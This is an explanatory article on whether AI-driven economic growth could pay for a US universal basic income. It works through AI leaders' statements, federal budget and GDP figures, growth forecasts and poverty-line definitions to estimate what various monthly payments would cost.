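# Paying for a Universal Basic Income out of AI-Driven Growth: Output per Person, Poverty Lines and Annual Cost

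## Universal basic income and the claim that AI growth can pay for it

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment that a government makes to every individual, with no income test and no work requirement. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence, and the most common objection has always been its cost. Several people who run AI companies, or used to work at one, now argue that AI will weaken this objection by raising output so much that a government could use part of the gain to send everyone a monthly check. Most of the debate and most of the calculations concern the United States.

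A universal basic income costs some share of what the country produces, and that share falls if output grows faster than the payment. People disagree mainly about which numbers to use and whether a government could collect the money.

### Basic income and its relatives

The Basic Income Earth Network, the charity that published Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026), defines a basic income as a periodic cash payment to every individual, without a means test (a check on income or wealth) or work requirement. A millionaire therefore gets the same payment as a cleaner, and a couple gets two payments. Many proposals that use the name pay only adults, or pay less for children, which noticeably changes the cost.

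A guaranteed income tops up low incomes and shrinks as other income rises. Suppose the guarantee is $1,000 a month and the take-back rate is 50%, meaning the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar of other income. Someone with no other income gets the full $1,000, someone who earns $1,000 gets $500, and someone who earns $2,000 gets nothing. The government sends out far less money than under a UBI of the same size, but the difference between the two schemes can be much smaller after counting the taxes that pay for the UBI.

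A one-off payment, like the checks the US government sent out during the pandemic, is not a basic income either. A basic income is meant to let people plan their lives around it, and a single payment can't do that. A single check of $1,200 also costs only a tenth as much as $1,000 a month for a year, and it costs nothing in later years.

Other schemes give people a share in capital, so that their income comes from assets that they own or that the state owns for them. Trammell and Ho (2026) sort the main proposals for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at essentially all tasks, in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. Under "universal basic capital", the government gives each citizen assets, such as shares in an index fund or in AI firms, and people live off the dividends. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state keeps the assets and pays out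 the dividends, as Alaska does.

Trammell and Ho distinguish these schemes from a UBI by control, because a UBI lasts only as long as governments keep paying it. Some people worry that governments would lose interest in citizens whose labor had become nearly worthless. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already make large transfers to the elderly and the disabled. They deliberately set aside how the state would raise the revenue and how much of GDP it would take, though whether any of the schemes is affordable depends on the answers.

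### What AI leaders have said

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states the claim most plainly in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He begins with the usual view that growth is fragile and that redistribution puts some of it at risk, but suspects that powerful AI may change this. If AI can do most cognitive tasks far better than people, growth could become extremely fast, and AI could replace human labor more broadly and for longer than earlier technologies did. The hard part would then be sharing the proceeds.

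Amodei first wants better data on job losses and incentives for employers to keep people on. He would add long-term income support only if the displacement is large and permanently lowers the demand for labor. He writes that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax (the tax on profits from selling assets) could then finance a universal basic income, and that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity."

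A tax base is the income or property that a tax applies to. Growth can enlarge the base, but revenue also depends on the tax rate and on who earns the new income. In this passage, Amodei gives neither a tax rate nor a size for the payment. His company, Anthropic, is more guarded. Its companion page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sets out responses to unemployment of roughly 5%, 10%, and unprecedented levels, and mentions basic income only for the last, alongside sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing. Anthropic expects to need new sources of tax revenue in that case, which suggests it does not think growth under the existing tax code would be enough.

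Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has raised his forecast several times, as Gioino recounts in *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income* (2026). In 2016 he saw a good chance that automation would lead to a UBI. In 2023 he told the UK's AI safety summit that the result would instead be "universal high income", without explaining the difference. On December 6, 2026 he predicted "universal epic income" within five to ten years, when anyone who wants to could go to the moon or Mars.

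In April 2026 Musk called for "checks issued by the Federal government" in a post quoted in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026). He argued that there would be no inflation, because AI and robots would produce goods and services far in excess of the increase in the money supply. That may answer the worry that more money spent on the same goods will raise prices, but it leaves open whose income the checks would come out of. Even if the government created the money, the people cashing the checks would buy a share of the country's output, leaving the rest for everyone else. When the podcast host Tim Pool asked Musk in December where the average person would get the buying power, Musk's answer, by Gioino's account, involved no government payment. He said people could rent robots and earn more from them than the lease costs.

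Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has moved away from favoring cash payments. In 2016 he wrote that the idea of a basic income had intrigued him for a while and that he would help fund a study of it, as The New Republic recalls. By 2024 he was suggesting "universal basic compute", which Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* describes as giving everyone a share of the computing capacity behind a future AI model to use, resell or donate. In the spring of 2026 he told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, that he no longer believed in UBI as much as he once had. He said a fixed cash payment does not give people a "shared upside" as the balance between labor and capital shifts, according to remarks reposted in AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*. He now prefers collective ownership, "in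 compute or in equities or something else". Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, objects that such private schemes could make people dependent on corporations, and prefers public legislation and progressive taxes.

Altman seems to object mostly to the payment being fixed. A government could tie a cash payment to GDP, so that recipients share in the growth without owning anything. Ownership adds the control that Trammell and Ho describe, and the risk that the assets do badly.

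Miles Brundage, who was OpenAI's senior policy adviser and led its AGI readiness team until 2024, put numbers on the claim in August 2025. He wrote on X that $1,000 a month is relevant to what is feasible today, and $10,000 a month to what will be feasible "in a few years with AI-enabled growth". *AI-enabled growth could push universal basic income to $10,000 a month*, by midian182, quotes the post and gives some context. Brundage was talking about experiments. The study that Altman helped fund had given 1,000 people $1,000 a month and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month, and Brundage thought that a much more generous trial would show big effects. He was suggesting which trials are worth running, and he did not estimate the cost of a $10,000 payment. His version of the claim is still the easiest to check, because it includes a payment and a rough date. At 2024 levels of output, paying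 every adult $10,000 a month would take more than the whole of GDP.

### Measuring the economy and the budget

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. GDP per person is that value divided by the whole population, including children. It is much higher than a typical person's take-home income because it also counts things like company profits and the cost of replacing worn-out machines.

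To compare GDP across years, economists remove the effect of inflation and call the result "real" GDP. The adjustment can be large. In August 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, or BEA (2026), which compiles the US figures, estimated that second-quarter GDP had grown at an annual rate of 8.0% in current dollars but only 1.5% in real terms, with higher prices accounting for nearly all of the difference. A September revision raised the estimate of real growth for that quarter to 2.2% (BEA, *GDP Price Index*, 2026).

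Federal spending is what the US government pays out in a fiscal year, which runs from October to September. Revenue is what it takes in, mostly from taxes. The deficit is the amount by which spending exceeds revenue, and the government borrows to cover it. The table uses 2024 as the base year and shows the latest full budget year beside it.

| Quantity | 2024 (base year) | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
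| GDP | $29.3 trillion | about $32 trillion |
| Population | 340.1 million | – |
| Adults | 267 million (78.5% of the population) | – |
| GDP per person | $86,150 | – |
| Federal spending | $6.74 trillion (23.0% of GDP) | $7.40 trillion (about 23%) |
| Federal revenue | $4.92 trillion (16.8% of GDP) | $5.40 trillion (about 17%) |
| Federal deficit | $1.82 trillion (6.2% of GDP) | $1.99 trillion (6.2%) |

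The 2026 budget figures come from Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). The 2024 figures follow from the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Combined Statement of Receipts, Outlays, and Balances of the United States Government* (2025), which lists fiscal 2025 spending of $7,010 billion and revenue of $5,235 billion, and the change in each from the year before. The 2026 GDP figure of about $32 trillion is the $1.99 trillion deficit divided by 0.062, since the Treasury put the deficit at 6.2% of GDP but declined to say which GDP estimate it had used.

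Between the two columns, GDP in dollars, spending and revenue each grew by about a tenth, so the deficit stayed at the same share of GDP. Growth over those two years left no spare money for a new program. This is weak evidence about an AI boom, since the period is short and much of the increase was inflation, but it does show that existing programs and debts can absorb new revenue as it arrives. Debt service alone cost $1.36 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to Reuters.

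### Cost as a share of GDP

The cost of a basic income before any taxes come back is the yearly payment times the number of people who receive it. GDP is GDP per person times the population. Dividing the cost by GDP gives:

> cost as a share of GDP = (yearly payment × share of people paid) ÷ GDP per person

The equation no longer depends on the size of the country. It is true by definition, so anyone who disputes a result has to dispute one of the three numbers on the right-hand side.

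On 2024 figures, paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost 10.9% of GDP. Each adult would receive $12,000 a year, and adults are 78.5% of the population, so the cost averages $9,420 per resident, or 10.9% of the $86,150 GDP per person. In total, $12,000 for each of 267 million adults is $3.2 trillion, which is the same share of the $29.3 trillion GDP. If children received the full amount too, the cost would rise to 13.9% of GDP.

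The payment and GDP per person have to be in dollars of the same year. If the population has grown by 1% since 2024, GDP per person in fiscal 2026 was around $93,000, and paying every adult $1,000 a month would have cost about 10.1% of GDP, down from 10.9%. Part of that fall comes from real growth, but much of it comes from inflation, which also reduced what the $1,000 could buy.

Falling prices would cause the opposite confusion. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Altman had predicted measured GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world". If real output per person doubled while prices fell by three quarters, GDP per person in dollars would halve, and $1,000 a month for every adult would cost 22% of GDP, which looks unaffordable. But each check would buy four times as much as before. A $250 check would buy what $1,000 once did and would cost about 5.5% of GDP, half the original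 share, because real output had doubled.

The identity also helps distinguish two promises that public statements tend to blur. If the payment keeps the same buying power while real GDP per person doubles, its cost as a share of GDP halves. If the payment doubles too, its cost stays at 10.9% of GDP, and the government has to collect the same share of the economy as before. Trammell and Ho mean the second kind of payment. They treat a UBI as a given percentage of GDP and remark that, with GDP exploding, "universal high income" might be the better name. Amodei's sentence about the tax base is compatible with either. Musk and Brundage forecast growing payments, which extra output makes easier to afford only if output grows faster than the payments.

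## Output per person and how fast AI might raise it

Growth compounds, so a few extra percentage points a year make a very large difference within a decade. If real GDP per person starts at Y and grows at a rate g for n years, it ends at:

> Y × (1 + g)^n

The table applies this to the 2024 figure of $86,150, in constant 2024 dollars.

| Yearly growth | After 10 years | After 20 years | Time to double |
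|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $105,000 | $128,000 | 35 years |
| 5% | $140,000 | $229,000 | 14 years |
| 10% | $223,000 | $580,000 | 7 years |
| 20% | $533,000 | $3.3 million | 4 years |

Real GDP per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the internet, according to *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory. Postwar Japan doubled its GDP every decade, which takes growth of about 7% a year, but it was catching up with richer countries and could copy what they already did.

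Most forecasts are for total GDP. Growth per person is roughly total growth minus population growth, which the Congressional Budget Office projects at 0.3% a year over the next decade (Bove 2026, *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*).

### Official projections

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget agency, published its latest ten-year outlook in February 2026. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that real GDP will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036, or about 1.5% per person. At that rate, GDP per person would rise from $86,150 to about $100,000 in ten years.

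CBO's projection includes a small effect from AI. CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year over the coming decade to growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* defines as output compared with the combined inputs of labor and capital. It also assumes that output in 2036 will be 1% higher than without AI, which is about $1,000 per person. As quoted by Quartz, the outlook limits the estimate to generative AI applications "currently in production", so the estimate seems to leave out whatever later models can do. CBO (2026) expects an aging population and slow growth of the labor supply to offset some of the gain.

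Phillip Swagel, CBO's director, said in October 2026 that the forecasts due early in 2027 would include the agency's views on AI and show stronger growth, according to Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*. The White House already expects much faster growth than CBO. Kevin Hassett, who chairs its National Economic Council, predicted 5% growth for 2027, but Chinn (2026), in *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast*, found in August that reported GDP was tracking the lower average forecast from a Wall Street Journal survey.

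In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider a scenario in which AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year more to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector than CBO assumes. That sector is about three quarters of the economy, so GDP growth rises directly by 0.38 points. Higher productivity also attracts more investment, and GDP ends up about 5% above CBO's path after ten years, 10% after twenty and 16% after thirty. An AI effect six times the size of CBO's would therefore bring GDP per person to about $105,000 in ten years, instead of $100,000. Dynan and colleagues offer this as an illustration and attach no probability to it.

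### Multiplying tasks by savings

Several economists estimate how much AI will add to growth by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI can affect, the fraction of that work that firms would find worth automating, and the percentage they would save on it. With invented numbers, if AI can affect 20% of all work, firms use it for a quarter of that, and the cost of those tasks falls by 15%, then total costs fall by 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.75%. Spread over ten years, that adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

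Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a similar result in 2024. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), he found that AI would add only around 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, because most tasks exposed to AI were low in value, could not yet be automated reliably, or both.

Other studies using similar methods with different inputs got much larger estimates. Karger and colleagues report that Aghion and Bunel got 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, using estimates of what GPT-4 could do with extra software around it. Filippucci, Gal and Schief got 0.25 to 0.6 points from a model with separate sectors. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts 40% of GDP as exposed but still finds a small effect. It projects that AI's contribution will peak at 0.2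 points in 2032 and that GDP will be 1.5% higher by 2035, because the boost to growth mostly fades once firms have adopted the technology.

The highest of these estimates, 1.3 points a year, is nearly twenty times Acemoglu's. Even so, adding it to CBO's 1.5% gives 2.8% annual growth, which would raise output per person to about $114,000 after ten years. The estimates rely on inputs that describe AI as it was in 2023 or 2024. A model that can reliably do a week of skilled work raises both the share of tasks affected and the savings on each, so the older figures look more like a lower bound than a central forecast.

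### Models of explosive growth

Models of very fast growth assume that AI can eventually do nearly all human work. In an ordinary economy, extra machines bring diminishing returns because the number of workers grows slowly. A common rule of thumb, which Windows on Theory uses, is that GDP is proportional to capital to the power 0.4 times labor to the power 0.6. Under this rule, doubling only the labor force raises GDP by about 50%, doubling only the machines raises it by about 30%, and doubling both doubles it. If AI can stand in for workers, a country can spend part of each year's output on adding both machines and AI workers.

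If AI also does research, it creates a second loop. Its new ideas raise productivity while the stock of machines and AI workers grows, and the growth rate itself can keep increasing. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of this kind in 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu gave explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labor. In a later model by Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI, while wages collapse unless the government redistributes income. Karger and colleagues summarize all three papers. Ten years of growth at 18% would raise GDP per person to about $451,000.

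Epoch AI, a research group, built its GATE model (2025) around the first loop. Spending on computing power and better algorithms lets AI take over a larger share of tasks, automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computing. Such models can show what would have to be true for growth to reach 10% or 20%. They are much less reliable as forecasts, because the result depends heavily on how easily AI can take over the last tasks, which nobody has measured.

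### Surveys of economists and forecasters

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts from companies and think tanks, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year up to 2030, a little above CBO's projection, and the other groups gave almost the same answer.

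The survey also asked for forecasts under a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, including research and all freelance software work, as cheaply and reliably as a person. Even then, the median economist predicted growth of 3.3% a year to 2030 and 3.5% in the late 2040s. AI experts predicted 3.7% and 5.3% for the same periods. The table converts some of these forecasts into GDP per person, subtracting 0.3% a year for population growth and assuming each rate lasts ten years.

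| Forecast | Real GDP growth | GDP per person after 10 years (2024 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | 1.8% | $100,000 |
| Dynan and colleagues, faster TFP growth | about 2.3% | $105,000 |
| Karger and colleagues, median economist | 2.5% | $107,000 |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid AI | 3.3% | $116,000 |
| Karger and colleagues, AI experts, rapid AI, late 2040s | 5.3% | $140,000 |

The forecasts span a wide range around the medians. For the late 2040s under rapid AI, the typical 90th-percentile forecast was 7% among economists and 9.3% among AI experts, some of whom went well above 10%. The sample is also small and probably unusual, because 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues invited finished the survey, which took eight hours on average.

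Economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14%, but that number may be out of date. The survey closed in February, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites the "recent apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. A higher probability wouldn't change the overall forecast much, though, because economists expect only moderately faster growth even if AI surpasses people. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth comes mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different views of how soon it will arrive.

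### Why the forecasts are so far apart

The main reason is the work that AI can't do. Windows on Theory explains this with a simplified version of a model by the economist Benjamin Jones. Let ρ be the share of tasks that only people can do, and let AI be λ times as productive as people at everything else. If all the tasks are needed, productivity is multiplied by:

> 1 ÷ (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ λ)

If half of all tasks need a person and AI is ten times as productive at the rest, output per worker rises by a factor of 1.8. Even if AI were infinitely productive, the factor would be only 2, because the tasks that need a person would still take half as long as all the work did before.

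By the same logic, the gain from automating any one part of the economy is limited. The post puts software at about 2% of GDP, so automating all of it would raise GDP by about 2%. Cognitive work is arguably at least 30% of GDP, and automating all of it would raise GDP by about 43%, or roughly 3.6% a year if it took a decade.

Running the formula backwards gives a rough test of the compounding table. Growth of 5% a year for ten years multiplies output by 1.63, so if automation is the only source of growth, people can keep at most 61% of the work. For 10% growth the limit is 39%, and for 20% it is 16%. Growth of 20% a year for a decade would therefore require AI and robots to take over at least five sixths of the work in the economy, including care, construction and repairs, unless AI also makes people much better at the work that remains.

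If AI took over about 9% of the remaining work every year and did it for almost nothing, output per worker could grow by at most 10% a year. Windows on Theory treats an automation rate like this as more reasonable than its most aggressive case, in which AI takes over three quarters of the remaining tasks every year. Automation over the past 80 years has been slow and steady by comparison.

New ideas can get around the cap, since a better drug or battery raises the value of work that people still do. But research that needs physical experiments has its own bottlenecks. Filippucci, Gal and Schief also stress that sectors that make little use of AI can hold back overall growth. As automated goods get cheaper, services such as haircuts and nursing take up a larger share of spending, so further progress in the automated sectors adds less to growth.

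AI also needs chips, power and buildings, and robots have to be built in factories. Carollo and colleagues find that investment in data centers has risen sharply and that prices for inputs such as memory chips have risen enough to push up overall inflation. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Money can relieve some of these shortages, but building takes time, so a model that assumes firms can buy computing power without delay will tend to predict growth too early.

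### What the latest data show

BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts real growth at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so the economy grew by about 1.1% during the third quarter.

This would be very good news for a basic income if it lasted, but a single quarter is weak evidence. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn 2026) shows that the first estimate for the same quarter was 0.9 percentage points lower, and that forecasters already expected growth to slow to 2.9% in the fourth quarter. Some of the growth also comes from building AI data centers, which GDP counts as they go up, whether or not their computers ever make anyone more productive.

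Productivity is a better guide. 虎嗅网's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026) summarizes a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. US labor productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022. The study attributes the increase to firms that kept staff they didn't need during the pandemic and later let them go. Productivity rose more in industries where this had happened most, while none of six measures of exposure to AI had a statistically significant effect. The San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms work their staff and machines, rose by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

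But Swagel says CBO has detected a rise in TFP. The two findings may be compatible, since a measure without that adjustment rises when firms use the same people more intensively. Carollo and colleagues agree with the think tank on the main point. They judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far and think most of the pickup came before generative AI spread.

The figures might also miss a real gain. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) notes that national accounts can understate quality improvements and time savings. It also cites the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in which firms first spend money on training and reorganization, so measured productivity stalls or falls before it rises.

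An effect as small as CBO's 0.1 points a year can't be detected in data that get revised by 0.9 points, so recent growth can't show whether Acemoglu or the critics who expect somewhat more are right. It does show that explosive growth hasn't started, since growth of 10% or 20% would be obvious within a few quarters.

### How much of GDP per person a country can hand out

GDP per person overstates what is available for payments, even if a government could collect all of it. Depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, machines and software, equals roughly a sixth of US GDP, which leaves about $72,000 of the $86,150 per person.

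A faster-growing economy also needs more new capital. Suppose the country's capital is worth three years of GDP and has to grow as fast as output. New investment then takes a share of GDP equal to three times the growth rate, which is 6% at 2% growth and 30% at 10%. The table adds a sixth of GDP for depreciation.

| Yearly growth | GDP per person after 10 years | Share going to replacement and new capital | Left to consume |
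|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $105,000 | 23% | $81,000 |
| 5% | $140,000 | 32% | $96,000 |
| 10% | $223,000 | 47% | $119,000 |
| 20% | $533,000 | 77% | $124,000 |

At 20% growth, GDP per person ends up more than twice as high as at 10%, but people have only about $5,000 more to consume because so much of the output is reinvested to sustain growth. They could consume far more once growth slowed. The factor of three is only an assumption, and better software might let output grow with much less capital. Short-lived chips increase the investment needed because they have to be replaced. Bove reports that large technology companies had committed around $650 billion to AI infrastructure for 2026, about 2% of GDP. If everything it bought had to be replaced after five years, maintaining the same capacity would cost $130 billion a year. The output left for consumption also has to cover existing public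 services such as health care and defense.

GDP includes profits made inside the country that go to owners abroad. For the United States this makes little difference today, because Americans receive a similar amount from their own investments in other countries. It could matter more in an AI boom, since Dynan and colleagues note that faster growth might attract foreign capital, and those investors will expect a return. A country that rents most of its AI from American companies would have a bigger problem, because part of what it pays would be income in the United States.

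Finally, GDP per person is a mean, which can be far above what a typical person has. If nine people each have $40,000 and a tenth has $501,500, the mean is $86,150. CBO (2026) projects that wages and salaries, the main income of most working people, will come to only 42% of GDP, or about $36,000 per resident. Growth can widen the gap between the mean and what a typical person has. In another of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, GDP is again about 16% higher after thirty years, but all of the additional income goes to the top fifth of the population.

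## Poverty lines and the monthly payment each one implies

People who propose a basic income often base its size on a poverty line. Depending on the line, the payment for an American adult ranges from about $850 a month to more than $2,000. A widely shared proposal for a higher line, from late 2025, would imply nearly $6,000. The choice also affects how much growth can help pay for the income, because some lines stay the same as a country gets richer and others rise with its income.

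### The official lines

The Census Bureau counts people as poor if their family's cash income before taxes is below a threshold. Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, developed the original thresholds in the early 1960s. Nobody had agreed on how much housing or transportation a family needs, but the Department of Agriculture had published food budgets for families under economic stress. Families in a 1955 survey had spent about a third of their income on food, so Orshansky multiplied the cost of a minimum food budget by three. She adjusted the result for couples and people living alone, because small households have relatively high fixed costs.

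Since then, the government has raised the thresholds only in line with consumer prices. The 48 thresholds vary with family size and members' ages, but they are the same in Manhattan as in rural Mississippi. The Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026) gives rough 2025 values of $16,330 for a person living alone, $20,730 for two people, $25,590 for three and $32,970 for four. In 2024, the thresholds for one and two people were $15,940 and $20,220. Someone living alone with no other income therefore needed $1,328 a month to reach the line in 2024, and $1,361 in 2025.

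The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes a simplified version, the poverty guidelines, which agencies use to decide who qualifies for certain programs. According to HHS's *2026 Poverty Guidelines Computations* (2026), the department raised the 2024 thresholds by 2.6% for inflation, then evened out the steps so that each additional person adds $5,680. Evening out the steps lowers the figure for one person from $16,359 to $15,960, or $1,330 a month. The guideline for four people is $33,000, or $2,750 a month, according to the Florida Office of Economic and Demographic Research's *2026 HHS Poverty Guidelines* (2026).

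In *Universal Basic Income Is Your Productivity Dividend*, UBI campaigner Scott Santens starts from the $1,330 figure and proposes $1,400 a month for each adult and $500 for each child. The child payment comes to $6,000 a year, slightly more than each extra person adds to the poverty guideline, so a parent would be above the guideline with any number of children.

The official measure is an awkward way to judge a UBI, though, because it counts cash before taxes and ignores refundable tax credits. The Census Bureau would presumably count all of a UBI paid as a monthly cash benefit, even for people who paid most of it back in new taxes. But if Congress paid the same UBI as a refundable tax credit, as it did with the pandemic checks, the official poverty rate wouldn't fall.

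### The supplemental measure and relative lines

The Census Bureau has also published a Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) since 2011, partly to answer complaints that the official thresholds are based on spending patterns from the 1950s. The SPM starts from families' recent median spending on food, clothing, shelter, utilities, telephone and internet. Statisticians multiply this by 0.83 to get a low budget for those items, then by 1.2 to cover other needs. The two factors nearly cancel out, so the line is about what the median family spends on these basics alone.

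For two adults and two children, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 Research Supplemental Poverty Measure Thresholds* (2026) puts the poverty line at $41,701 for renters and $34,326 for owners without a mortgage. The official threshold is $32,649. The Census Bureau adjusts the supplemental thresholds for local housing costs, so a uniform payment equal to the average line would be too low in an expensive city.

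The SPM also defines income differently. It adds tax credits and benefits such as food aid, and subtracts taxes, work expenses and out-of-pocket medical costs. A payment equal to the threshold might therefore leave someone with large medical bills in poverty. The Congressional Research Service reports a 2025 poverty rate of 13.1% under the SPM and 10.2% under the official measure.

A relative poverty line is a fraction of median income, usually 50% or 60%. The Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) gives a median household income of $87,460 for 2025, which puts the two lines at $43,730 and $52,476. The line depends heavily on which households the median covers. The Cato Institute's *$140,000 Poverty Line Laughably Wrong* cites a 2024 median of $132,959 for married couples with children, half of which is about $66,500.

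The table shows these lines as monthly amounts. The last column is for a payment that only adults receive, so parents' payments have to cover their children too. The relative lines use the median for households of all sizes.

| Line | Person living alone | Couple with two children | Per parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census threshold, 2025 | $1,361 | $2,721 | $1,360 |
| HHS guideline, 2026 | $1,330 | $2,750 | $1,375 |
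| SPM for renters, 2025 | – | $3,475 | $1,738 |
| 50% of median household income, 2025 | – | $3,644 | $1,822 |
| 60% of median household income, 2025 | – | $4,373 | $2,187 |

### Payments to individuals, lines for households

A UBI goes to individuals, while a poverty line applies to a family or household. People who live together share rent and heating, so in 2024 a second person added only $4,280 to the one-person threshold. Two single people with $10,500 each are far below the line for one person, but if they married, their joint income of $21,000 would put them just above the line for two.

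The next table compares three possible payments with the 2024 thresholds, for households with no other income.

| Household | Threshold | $12,000 per adult | $16,000 per adult | $16,000 per adult, $8,000 per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adult | $15,940 | $12,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Two adults | $20,220 | $24,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| One adult, two children | about $25,000 | $12,000 | $16,000 | $32,000 |
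| Two adults, two children | $31,812 | $24,000 | $32,000 | $48,000 |

The familiar $1,000 a month leaves a person living alone $3,940 a year below the poverty line but puts a couple $3,780 above it. A payment of $16,000 a year per adult lifts the person living alone just over the line and puts the couple 58% above theirs. At that level, a single parent with two children is still about $9,000 a year short.

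If only adults received payments, bringing each household to its poverty line would take $843 a month for each member of a childless couple, $1,328 for someone living alone, and about $2,080 for a single parent of two. A government could save money by paying couples less per person, but it would then have to check who lives with whom, and some people would gain by living apart or pretending to. Adding a payment for each child would bring single parents up to the line at a much lower cost than raising the payment for every adult.

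### The dispute over a $140,000 line

In November 2025, Michael Green, the chief strategist at Simplify Asset Management, argued in *The Valley of Death* that the official poverty line is far too low. He wrote that Orshansky's rule made sense when housing was relatively cheap and few families paid for childcare, but that it no longer describes what a family needs.

In Noahpinion's *The "$140,000 poverty line" is very silly*, the economist Noah Smith quotes the calculation. Green observed that groceries now take up only 5% to 7% of most families' spending, replaced Orshansky's multiplier of 3 with 16, and arrived at close to $140,000 for a family of four. He also drew up a budget for two working parents with two children, which came to $136,500 with taxes, including $32,773 for childcare, $23,267 for housing and $14,828 for transportation.

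Green's first method amounts to this formula:

> poverty line = minimum food budget ÷ share of spending that goes to food

In *How Not to Redefine Poverty* (American Enterprise Institute, 2025), Scott Winship tried to reproduce Green's result. The federal poverty guideline for a family of four was $31,200 in 2024, and a third of that, $10,400, is the food budget. Dividing the budget by a food share of 7% or 8% gives $149,000 or $130,000, which matches Green's range, although the multiplier is then 12.5 to 14.3 rather than 16. But Orshansky's one third covered all food, while Green's share leaves out restaurant meals. All food made up 12.9% of spending in 2023, which gives a poverty line of about $80,600.

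Winship's more basic objection is based on Engel's law, which holds that societies spend a smaller share of their income on food as they grow richer. The formula treats a falling food share as a sign that everything else has become harder to afford. With the 1901 food share of 42.5%, the formula would give a line of only $24,470 in 2024 dollars, even though Americans were far poorer then. Smith adds that the poorest Americans still spend about a third of their income on food, so a multiplier based on their budgets would still be about three.

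A simpler problem with Green's household budget was that it used costs from Essex County, New Jersey. Jeremy Horpedahl replied in Economist Writing Every Day's *Poverty Lines Are Hard to Define* (2025) that the same living-wage calculator gives $93,755 for Lynchburg, Virginia, which Green had by then suggested as a more typical city. Childcare for two costs $12,544 there. Green conceded that Essex County was expensive and said he was mainly concerned about families who struggle above the official poverty line and lose benefits as they earn more.

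That concern has some support. Horpedahl cites United Way figures that put 20% of married couples with children and 75% of single mothers below a basic survival budget. He also found that an example family in Lynchburg gains almost nothing by raising its earnings from $45,000 to $62,000, because its benefits shrink. A UBI wouldn't shrink as earnings rose, though he considers it very expensive.

Tyler Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *The myth of the $140,000 poverty line* (2025) that prices are high largely because so many more Americans can afford to buy things. This is a good answer to the claim that the typical family is poor, but a low-income family still has to compete with those richer buyers for a place to live. *The $140,000 Question* calls Green's $140,000 line absurdly high and the official line arbitrary and too low.

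A basic income of $140,000 a year for a couple with two children would pay each parent $5,833 a month, and paying every adult that much would take nearly two thirds of 2024 GDP. The Lynchburg budget implies $3,906 a month for each parent. Both figures are poor guides to a basic income because they are based on the expenses of parents who work. Childcare and transportation make up 40% of Green's budget before taxes, and a parent who lived on the payment without a job would need much less of either.

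### How the lines move as the economy grows

If real GDP per person doubled, the official poverty threshold for a person living alone would still be $1,361 a month in 2025 dollars, because it is adjusted only for inflation. If median household income also doubled, a poverty line set at half the median would rise to $87,460 a year, which is today's median household income.

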